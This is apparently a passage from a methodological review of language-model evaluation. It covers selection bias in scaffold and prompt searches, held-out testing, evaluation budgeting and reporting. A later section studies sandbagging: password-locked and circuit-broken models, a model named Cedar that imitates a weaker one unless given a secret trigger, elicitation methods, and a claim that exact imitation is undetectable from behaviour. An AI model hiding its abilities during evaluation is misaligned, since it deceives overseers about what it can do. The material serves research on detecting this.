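Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a clear case of selection bias with language models. They compared three methods of searching for a scaffold, here a program that can call GPT-4.1 Nano up to ten times to solve a mathematics problem. In the two elaborate methods, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, a language model writes new scaffolds after seeing earlier ones. In the simple method, a language model wrote 50 working scaffolds, each without seeing the others, and the researchers kept the best. All three methods scored each scaffold on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for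 school students, with three attempts at each problem. The researchers then tested the selected scaffolds on AIME 2025.

Every searched scaffold lost more than 10 points between the two years. Majority vote, which nobody had tuned, lost about 5, probably because the 2025 problems were harder. That leaves more than 5 points that problem difficulty doesn't explain. On the test, all the searched scaffolds did worse than majority vote.

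Selection bias is about the right size to explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimated that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts at each problem, over 20 times the usual number. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about √20 times larger, or 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear 2.25 × 2.2 ≈ 5 points too good. This check is rough because the estimate of 60 comes from a majority vote of five, and other scaffolds may be noisier.

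The researchers then ran each selected scaffold ten times. In the original scores, the independently written scaffold seemed to have beaten ShinkaEvolve's. With ten runs the difference disappeared, and a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the other. A reader of the original scores might have wasted time explaining why one search method was better.

However, large improvements can persist in a new test. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had several newer models search for scaffolds, again for GPT-4.1 Nano. The searches used AIME 2025, with three evaluations per problem. The researchers then froze each chosen scaffold and ran it with fresh responses on the 90 AIME problems from 2023, 2024 and 2026. MLExpert is also the name of their own model, which they trained from Qwen3.6-35B to run machine-learning experiments.

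| Scaffold | AIME 2025, used in the search | Three other years |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five, no search | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| Found by Qwen3.6-35B | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Found by Kimi-K3 | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Found by MLExpert | 46.7% | 43.7% |
| Found by GLM-5.3 | 47.8% | 48.1% |

Qwen's scaffold scored 4.5 points above majority vote in the search, but slightly below it when retested. The search used only 30 problems, which gave the scaffold's first score a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so the lead could easily have been noise. GLM-5.3's scaffold led majority vote by 23 points in both tests. When the real differences between configurations are much larger than the noise, the configuration with the highest score is usually among the best.

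### Held-out questions

The most reliable correction is to split the benchmark into a *tuning set* and a *held-out set* before the search starts. The search uses only the tuning set, and the evaluator then runs the chosen configuration once on the held-out set. Because the held-out questions played no part in any choice, luck on the tuning set doesn't carry over to them, and the held-out score has no selection bias.

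Holding back questions leaves fewer for the search. If the evaluator holds back 200 of a benchmark's 500 questions, the search has only 300, and the held-out score still has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Holding questions back also does not help the search choose better settings.

The correction works only if the held-out set plays no part in choosing the configuration. If the evaluator tests five finalists on 200 held-out questions and reports the highest score, choosing among them brings back a bias of up to 4 points. The evaluator should instead choose one configuration before using the held-out set, then publish its held-out score even if the default scores higher. Trying a few prompts on the whole benchmark before splitting it also lets the held-out questions influence the choice.

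The default configuration should also be scored on the same held-out questions, because the quantity of interest is usually the difference between its score and the selected configuration's. By Wang's rule of thumb, this difference has about the same standard error as a single score. The held-out set would then need about 1,000 questions, with one response each, for the 95% interval around a 3-point improvement to exclude zero. With four responses per question and the division of noise assumed earlier, about 410 questions would be enough. That requires around 1,640 responses per configuration instead of 1,000, which is worthwhile if new questions are harder to get than responses.

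Some researchers set aside two sets of questions, one to choose among the finalists and one for the final held-out test. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 data sets in which the extra selection set made the chosen settings worse, because it left less data for the search. When questions are scarce, it is often better to use the budget to retest the finalists on the tuning set.

### Retesting the finalists

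Most configurations in a search are clearly poor, so measuring them precisely is wasteful. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which scores every scaffold on fewer attempts and then retests the most promising ones on more. They estimate that retesting the top 20% costs about half as much as giving every scaffold the larger test. Among independently written scaffolds, the cascade selected one that beat every scaffold chosen without it and performed about as well as a majority vote of ten.

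For final results, they recommend an effective test size of at least 300 questions, which for AIME means ten attempts at each of 30 problems. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of lucky responses, but ten attempts at each of 30 problems are less informative than one attempt at each of 300. If a scaffold's chance of success varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy on 30 problems has a standard error of at least 5.5 percentage points as an estimate of its accuracy on similar problems, however many attempts it makes at each one.

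The retest scores should come from fresh responses only. Averaging them with the original score keeps part of the luck that made the configuration a finalist.

*Successive halving* extends the cascade to several rounds. Starting with 48 configurations, it could work like this:

1. Run all 48 on the same 50 questions and keep the best 24.
2. Run those on another 50 questions and keep the best 12 by their scores on all 100.
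3. Run those on another 100 questions and keep the best six.
4. Run those on another 200 questions and choose the best on all 400.

This takes 6,000 responses, compared with 19,200 for running every configuration on all 400 questions. However, it can drop the best configuration in an early round, because with 50 shared questions, a configuration that is really 4 points better than another will score lower about 28% of the time. *Racing* methods reduce this risk by dropping a configuration only when its results are clearly worse, but the number of responses they need is harder to predict.

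Using the same questions for every configuration is the only remedy that requires no extra computation. It makes comparisons more precise, as the calculation for the 50 configurations showed. Wang estimates that researchers can detect a difference between two typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems if it is at least about 11 points when they treat the scores as independent, or 8 when they compare results problem by problem. Averaging many responses to each problem as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. A search can gain precision in the same way, but the more it relies on one set of questions, the more it needs a separate set for the final score.

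### Choosing by the posterior mean

Another correction uses a Gaussian process (GP) and needs no extra trials. The evaluator chooses the configuration with the highest posterior mean, rather than the highest observed score, because the posterior mean gives less weight to noisier scores.

In the case where true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.46. If the configurations are unrelated, the posterior mean for an observed score y is

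60 + (3² / (3² + 3.46²)) × (y − 60) = 60 + 0.43 × (y − 60).

The correction lowers the highest observed score from 70.3% to 64.4%, which equals the average true accuracy of the winning configuration. It works even though that configuration was the best of 50, because it already accounts for very high scores usually being lucky. When configurations are related, the correction lowers a high score more if neighbouring configurations had mediocre scores than if they also did well, and the choice of configuration improves too.

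But this correction depends on the GP's assumptions. If the noise term is too small, with a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 3.46, the posterior mean for the same score is 69.3%, and nearly all the bias remains. If the standard deviation is set to 10 points, the posterior mean is 60.9%, and the search appears to have found almost no improvement.

An evaluator who estimates the noise by repeating one configuration on the tuning set measures only the randomness in the responses, because the questions stay the same. The GP then treats a configuration that happens to suit those questions as truly better, so its posterior mean predicts the score on those questions and may still be too high for new ones. A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) has no posterior mean, so a search that uses it has to rely on retesting.

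Schneider and colleagues cite evidence from training settings that choosing a configuration by its posterior mean improves results on new data. It makes sense to choose the configuration this way and score it on a held-out set.

### EvalAlloc

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, combined several of these remedies and measured the savings. Their method, EvalAlloc, starts from the idea that a search needs only rough scores to keep moving in the right direction, but accurate ones to make its final choice. Each search proposed 80 scaffolds and had 300 tuning questions. The method works as follows:

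1. Run the first ten valid scaffolds on all 300 questions.
2. Find the 54 questions that separate these scaffolds best. A question that every scaffold gets right, or every scaffold gets wrong, says nothing about which is better.
3. Run each later scaffold on those 54 questions and six others. A statistical model, fitted to the first ten scaffolds, predicts its results on the remaining 240, and the search receives an estimated score for all 300.
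4. After the search, use successive halving to choose the winner. The rounds cover 30, 60, 120 and 300 questions and keep 30, 15, eight and finally one scaffold. Results from the search count towards these totals, so only the missing questions need new runs.

If all 80 scaffolds are valid, the search stage takes 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 runs, which is 30% of the 24,000 needed to test every scaffold in full. The final choice requires additional runs.

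Luo and colleagues tested EvalAlloc with two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks of reading, fact-checking and instruction following. They scored each winner on about 300 separate test questions. The table gives the average test score over the four benchmarks, with three searches for each, and the amount of evaluation used, as a share of 80 full evaluations.

| How the search spent its evaluations | ShinkaEvolve: score / cost | AdaEvolve: score / cost |
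|---|---|---|
| All 300 questions for every scaffold | 69.7% / 84% | 70.9% / 99% |
| A random half of the questions for each scaffold | 69.1% / 42% | 68.9% / 49% |
| Cascade: 60 questions, then 300 for promising scaffolds | 69.5% / 47% | 70.1% / 56% |
| No scores during the search, then successive halving | 67.8% / 22% | 64.0% / 23% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% / 44% | 72.3% / 46% |

EvalAlloc used about half as many runs as full evaluation, and the scaffolds it selected scored slightly higher. The saving is more certain than the improvement, because EvalAlloc's test scores on the fact-checking benchmark had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between searches, and three searches are too few to establish an advantage of about 1 point. The saving was smaller in tokens. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% of the runs but 65% of the tokens that full evaluation used, since better scaffolds and more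 informative questions tended to need longer responses.

Removing the final successive halving lowered the average test score with ShinkaEvolve by 1.7 points and reduced the cost from 44% to 27%. Replacing the informative questions with random ones lowered the score by 2.9 points.

A separate analysis used searches in which every scaffold had a score on all 300 questions, and looked at pairs of scaffolds whose full scores were within 3 points. With 60 questions per scaffold, 73% of these pairs were ordered correctly when all scaffolds shared an informative set of questions. The figure was 65% with a shared random set and 63% with a different random set for each scaffold. So most of the gain came from choosing informative questions, and sharing random ones helped only a little.

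EvalAlloc should transfer to a search over prompts and decoding settings, because it changes only how the search scores its candidates, but Luo and colleagues did not test this. The final stage would need to change, because it reuses results from the search. They ran the model at temperature 0, where repeated responses are usually similar. At a higher temperature, a scaffold that scored well by chance during the search would carry those results into the final comparison. Generating new responses for the last few candidates would prevent this, but it would take more model calls.

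### What to report

A tuned score is hard to interpret without knowing how much searching produced it. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) notes that running more experiments raises the expected best result and that researchers usually don't report how many they ran, so results from different teams are not directly comparable. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers on language processing. Of these, 74% gave the best settings found, but only 10% gave the number of trials in the search and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

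They propose plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, which requires no new experiments. Given a set of scores from random search, the expected best of n trials is

Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of observed scores at or below v, or strictly below it. If five random trials scored 58%, 60%, 61%, 63% and 66%, the expected best is 61.6% for one trial, 63.1% for two and 64.9% for five.

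A claim that one model beats another may be true only for a particular search budget. Dodge and colleagues tuned a simple classifier and a neural network on the same task. The simple classifier had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the network did better with more.

The curve assumes that trials are independent draws, so it suits random search and the random initial sample of a Bayesian search, but not the guided trials that follow. For those, the evaluator can repeat the whole search several times and plot the average best score after each trial. The curve also uses tuning scores, so it includes selection bias. For the 50 equal configurations, it would climb from 60% to nearly 68% even though all the configurations are equally good. To see how much of a climb is real, the evaluator can add the held-out scores of the configurations that led after, say, 10, 25 and 50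 trials, provided that nobody uses those scores to choose among them.

A complete report would give the search space, the search method, the number of trials, the number of questions and responses per trial, and the rule for choosing the final configuration. It would also give held-out scores with intervals for that configuration and the default. For example, the results might read, "The best of 50 trials scored 68% on 200 tuning questions. On 300 held-out questions, the same configuration scored 61% (95% interval 55% to 67%) and the default scored 60%. The difference was 1 point (95% interval −5 to 7)."

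## What a search over settings cannot find

A search over settings can find at most the best configuration in its search space. Let X be that space, f(x) the true score of configuration x, and x̂ the configuration the search returns. Then

f(x̂) ≤ max f(x) for x in X ≤ the best score the model could reach by any method.

More trials or a better surrogate can bring a search closer to the best result in its space, but the search still can't find methods that nobody included in that space. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the language model's ability.

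Sampling error loosens the bound a little. If the chosen configuration scores 61% on 300 held-out questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true accuracy is at least 56%. The highest score from the search can't serve as a bound, because selecting the highest of many noisy scores biases it upward.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no evaluation of this kind gives an upper bound on a model's performance, because there is no principled way to tell whether better elicitation was possible. Its example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when given several. A search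 over temperature in the original set-up could not have included that scaffold.

### Scaffolds and instructions that someone has to invent

Newer models can also depend heavily on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. At the harder level, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most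 capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

Changes to an agent's instructions can be just as important. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt for generating poems that a hidden judge would like, and could ask the judge for a limited number of scores along the way. Two changes made by hand roughly doubled its final score at every budget:

- The new instructions told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it on how to test ideas.
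- Whenever the agent submitted its work, the scaffold replaced it with a fresh copy, which received the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results.

The second change helped partly because the agent tended to stop with much of a large budget unused. But telling it to work harder after each submission did not solve this. In 13 of 15 runs with that instruction, the agent wrote that it had run out of improvements, with more than half the budget left on average.

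A search could have included both successful changes as options, but only after someone had thought of them. Some of the gain also came from the extra information that a near-perfect prompt exists for the task. An evaluator often won't know whether one exists for a new task.

### Training a few parameters

A search over inference settings does not cover fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a particular task. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original models and fully fine-tuned ones, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

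So few numbers can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the model. *Bits That Count* (2026) supports this interpretation. It found that teaching a new ability takes orders of magnitude more information than bringing out an existing one, for which a single example is sometimes enough.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). In the paper's second experiment, which used a different set-up, the untrained model already scored 88% on GSM8K. Most of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from correcting how the model answered, and a better prompt might have done the same. The result doesn't prove that a search over prompts would have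 missed this ability.

The second experiment used harder problems and gives stronger evidence. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. But Morris and colleagues took the untrained scores from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of this gain too.

### The Elicitation Game

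A more direct test is to hide a known ability and try to recover it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They made the ability harder to recover in a second set of models by using circuit breaking, which also trains a model's internal representations to differ when the password is missing.

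On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use fine-tuning whenever they can.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tested several methods on password-locked and circuit-broken versions of two Mistral models. Prefilling starts the model's response with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer. Five-shot prompting uses five few-shot examples, and noise injection adds small random changes to all the weights. Accuracy without the password, in per cent, was:

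| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five-shot prompting | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict Hofstätter and colleagues' advice. The likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used very few training examples and got widely varying results, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs of full fine-tuning on the locked base model. But Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a few high-quality examples were often sufficient,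 so the quality of the examples or the details of the training may matter too.

Prefilling and few-shot examples are inference settings, so a search can include them wherever the provider allows it. A search that included five-shot prompting but not prefilling would have missed 34 points on the circuit-broken base model.

The best method also depends on the model. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to underperform on MMLU exam questions. Five-shot prompting raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73%, ahead of full fine-tuning at 64%. The same prompting lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24% to 16%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68%.

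### Models that underperform on purpose

*Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those two. One of them, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless its input began with a secret string of special tokens.

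The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, much as a small prompt search would. Cedar's scores improved less than the genuine 8-billion-parameter model's, and unrelated prompts sometimes helped honest models just as much. The team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five that should be deployed.

Once the team could train the models, training on a single correct solution raised Cedar's scores above its scores with the password. The same method would have raised the other sandbagging model's score on hacking challenges by 35 points. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation. Some honest models also gained about 10 points on certain tasks, so a large gain from training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

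If a language model scores low under most configurations and high under only a few, a surrogate model is unlikely to help find those few. After many low scores, a Gaussian process predicts low scores for similar configurations too. Suppose 50 varied configurations all score about 25%, and the fitted prior standard deviation is 1 point. A configuration that scores 70% would then be 45 standard deviations above the prediction. Expected improvement would be close to zero everywhere, and a stopping rule based on it would end the search. A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) has the same problem, because the configurations it groups as good are only those whose low scores were slightly higher by chance.

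The surrogate can't distinguish this from a model that lacks the ability. If one prompt in a list of 5,000 unlocks the ability, 60 trials have a 1.2% chance of including that prompt. The surrogate's guidance doesn't improve the odds, because the failed trials give no information about where the prompt is. The search couldn't find Cedar's password at all, because it wouldn't be on the list.

Some searches in materials science face a milder version of this problem. *tidyHEBO* (2026) describes tests on simulated materials in which only a tiny region scores well and the rest of the space gives little information. HEBO, a general-purpose Bayesian optimiser, beat random search but only came close to the weaker versions of ZoMBI, a method designed for such problems. A search for a password has even less information to use, since a nearly correct guess may score no better than any other prompt.

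Flat scores would look odd to an evaluator who expected the settings to matter. Cedar's imitation of the smaller model is harder to notice because its scores should respond to temperature and prompts roughly as the smaller model's do. The surrogate could fit these scores well, and the search could find a real improvement, but it would be optimising the settings for the imitation.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no evaluator who observes only a model's behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, because every test gets the response the weaker model would have given. The proof covers only exact imitation, and a real model may make mistakes. Access to the model's internals can also help. In the auditing game, a simple classifier that read Cedar's internal activity indicated deception, although the team didn't trust it enough to act on it.

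### When a search over settings is enough

A search over settings still has practical advantages. It doesn't need the model's weights, so outside evaluators can run it on closed models and other teams can repeat it. It can take little compute when the benchmark is small. The search can also include scaffolds, although small test sets make the choice of the best one unreliable.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested how much a search over scaffolds can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. An AI coding agent read the code, scores and records of earlier scaffolds and proposed new ones. On LawBench, a legal benchmark, the chosen scaffold raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points. This was 16 points higher than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored with the original scaffold.

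But 21 of those 25 points came from questions that the smaller model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. Its pass@64 rose by only 3 points and stayed below the larger model's. Results on hard questions from HotpotQA were similar. Qwen3-8B's pass@128 was 71% before the search and 71% to 73% after it, while the larger Qwen3-32B reached 78% with the original scaffold. In these cases, the search mostly helped the model succeed more often on questions it could already sometimes solve, so an evaluator who already uses pass@k with many attempts may gain little from it.

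A better scaffold can make new tasks solvable by giving the model information it lacked. For one HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold's second search query repeated the question and never retrieved the right article in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the producer's name, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

A settings search is enough if the held-out score is clearly above the level that matters, because the evaluator has then shown that the model has the ability. It is also enough for choosing settings for ordinary use, since an ability that users can't reach makes no difference to them.

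A low score is harder to interpret. It may be sufficient if the evaluator is only concerned about people with the same access and fewer resources, and has no reason to suspect sandbagging. Otherwise, the evaluator should also fine-tune the model on a few correct examples and compare the two scores on held-out questions. If fine-tuning raises the score only slightly, the search is less likely to have missed much of the model's ability. This check only works for tasks that someone can already demonstrate. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can write training examples for a type of attack that humans haven't discovered.

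## What this means for evaluations that use fixed settings

An evaluator who runs every model in one fixed configuration avoids the extra runs that a search needs. The same configuration can be well suited to one purpose and poorly suited to another, so the usefulness of the result depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how high a model can score, how it scores as people use it, or which of two models is better.

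### How one configuration can mislead

A fixed configuration usually gives too low an estimate of how high a model can score, and the evaluator doesn't know by how much. This does no harm if the score is already clearly above the level that matters. It also does little harm if extra effort hardly changes the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared the token limits typical of published evaluations with larger ones, and averaged the gains over six models:

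| Benchmark | Typical limit per attempt | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
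| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

The usual limit therefore understates performance by almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro but by about 12 points on FrontierMath, though the second figure comes from only 12 problems. Even if one setting doesn't affect scores on a benchmark, another may. On HealthBench, crediting models with their best submission instead of their first raised the success rate by 14 points.

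An evaluation with fixed settings can overestimate or underestimate how well a model performs in ordinary use. Testing at maximum reasoning effort gives too high an estimate for people who leave the effort at a lower default, while testing with a bare prompt gives too low an estimate for people who use the model inside a good coding tool. This problem doesn't arise when the evaluation uses the same configuration people actually use, as when a company tests its own customer-service assistant with the live prompt and settings.

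Fixed settings distort comparisons when they affect one model more than another, which is how tuning changed some of the model rankings described earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people. On its strictest measure, which requires a model to answer four related questions correctly every time, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% at the highest reasoning effort. At low effort, Neon's score barely changed but Astra's fell by 18 to 20 points, so an evaluator who fixed the effort at "low" to save money would put Neon more than ten points ahead.

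Changing the settings is less likely to reverse a large difference between models. GPT-6 Luna scored 26% on the same measure at its highest effort, so it would rank behind both models at either of their effort levels.

### One configuration for every model

Using one configuration takes little compute and is easy to repeat. Running six models once on 500 questions takes 3,000 responses, whereas giving each model the 12,000-response search described earlier would take 72,000. An evaluator who fixes the settings in advance also can't put more effort into tuning a favourite model.

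The same setting can have different effects on different models. At the effort level "xhigh", GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per response and Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852. Providers count these tokens differently, but probably not differently enough to explain a ratio of almost 50.

The same scaffold may not suit every model either. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared its general scaffolds with ones that developers had built for their own models. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used two scaffolds: ReAct, in which the model repeatedly takes an action and reads the result, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step.

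Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with ReAct and with Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 seemed to do somewhat better with Triframe than with OpenAI's Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant. The general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, therefore did not clearly lower either model's performance. But METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so testing both models with the same one of these scaffolds could give one model an advantage.

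A fixed rule for dividing a token budget can favour older models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. When a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, ten short attempts gave a higher average on all five benchmarks, but newer models gained less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt. An evaluation that always used ten short attempts would make progress between generations look smaller than it was.

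### Settings the provider recommends

Using each provider's recommended settings is a reasonable way to measure performance in ordinary use, because many people never change them. It also draws on the provider's knowledge of its own model without requiring a search. Evaluations under these settings compare products as their makers supply them, which is often the comparison a buyer wants.

Testing a model only at its default settings can miss its highest score. Providers may choose defaults to keep responses fast and cheap, and an attacker has no reason to stick to those defaults. An evaluator who leaves GPT-5.2 at its default effort, for example, tests a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off. The difference in score can be large even on easy questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure when it used no reasoning tokens, and 44.7% at high effort.

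For their main results, Kelly and colleagues kept each provider's default temperature and top-p but ran every model at the highest effort level they tested. This gives a better estimate of a model's reliability at full effort than of what a typical user gets. Providers can change their defaults, so an evaluation described only as using "default settings" may be impossible to repeat a few months later.

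### Equal tuning budgets

Giving each model the same tuning budget reduces the advantage of a model that happens to suit the evaluator's usual prompt, but it is not obvious how to measure that budget. If every model gets the same number of trials, a model that writes long responses uses far more computation, and if every model gets the same number of tokens, that model gets fewer trials. Equal spending makes more sense than either if the aim is to compare what someone could achieve with a given amount of money.

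Giving every model the same tuning budget doesn't guarantee that each gets equally close to its best performance. The starting prompts may come from work on one company's models, and some providers let users change more settings than others. Tuning also inflates noisier scores more, so the evaluator should compare the chosen configurations on questions that weren't used for tuning.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend a way to track progress that takes less compute. Evaluators run all the models under the same procedure up to a large token limit and plot each model's score against the number of tokens used. The plot shows whether one model is better at every token budget or only at large ones. This method covers only the token limit, but that setting can matter a great deal on long tasks.

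A full search for each model is most useful when the models' fixed-configuration scores are close. Tuning usually added only a few percentage points when token use stayed the same. It could easily reverse a 2-point lead, though the evaluator would need a large held-out set to be confident of the new order. It is unlikely to reverse a 20-point lead unless the original prompt or answer format was seriously wrong for one model.

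### Reporting the spread

An evaluation can also report how much a model's results vary, so that readers learn about its best and worst performance as well as its average. *Humanity's First Exam* reports this variation across repeated attempts and across closely related questions. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and each model answered every question six times.

Where pass@4 requires only one of four responses to be correct, pass^4 requires all four. If c of the six responses to a question are correct, then

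pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

Multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 responses are correct.

This measure is severe. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But pass^4 for the fourth question is 5/15, so the family's score is only 33%. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

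| Model | Single-try accuracy | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The five best models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but averaged 86% on consistency, which requires all 16 responses to be correct. The differences between models are much clearer in the third column than in the second, where all the models look nearly perfect. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

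Most of the fall to 86% comes from requiring correct answers to all four questions in a family, not from models changing their answers. For the five best models, requiring four correct responses to the *same* question lowered the average from 96.9% to 95.5%. If failures on the four questions were independent, the family score would be 0.955⁴, or about 83%, close to the actual 86%. The 86% figure is still the relevant one for someone who needs a series of answers to all be right.

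These scores are probably lower than the same models would get on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Individual people averaged 91% on the original question from each family, so the benchmark was not trivial for them either.

This spread comes from repeated attempts and different questions, mostly with the settings fixed. An evaluator could similarly report the spread in accuracy across configurations, for example as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. That would show how much accuracy a user could lose with poor settings and how much they might gain with better ones.

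The range would depend heavily on the search space, because including unreasonable temperatures lowers the bottom of the range without revealing anything about normal use. Noise also widens the range at both ends. In the earlier example of 50 equally good configurations, noise alone would typically spread the scores from about 52% to 68%. The evaluator should therefore estimate the spread of true accuracies rather than the spread of observed scores.

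A hierarchical model can do this by estimating the variation between questions, settings and repeated runs together. UK AISI's *HiBayES* is software for fitting such models. In one test, it estimated how reasoning effort and task difficulty affected four models' performance on GAIA. More effort helped some of the models. The estimates come with intervals, so a reader can tell a real effect of a setting from chance.

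### What official and laboratory guidance recommends

Official guidance increasingly allows settings to differ between models. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, says that evaluators should always score responses in the same way. It says that how far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on their aim, because a model's results with a prompt that works badly for it are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

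In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). Its principles for designing an evaluation include comparability, similarity to real use, cost control and getting the best performance from the model. These principles can conflict. Using one configuration helps comparability and keeps costs low, using the settings people actually have makes the evaluation more like real use, and tuning the settings helps get the best performance.

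Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommended adding reliability as a principle. It drew on a study that ran 14 models five times on each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. An evaluator who reports only accuracy would miss that difference.

There is broad agreement that the questions used for tuning should be separate from those used for the final evaluation. METR's March 2024 guidelines already used separate development and test tasks, and treated a much higher score on the development tasks as a warning of overfitting. AISI's protocol also requires this separation, along with a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a record of techniques that did not work.

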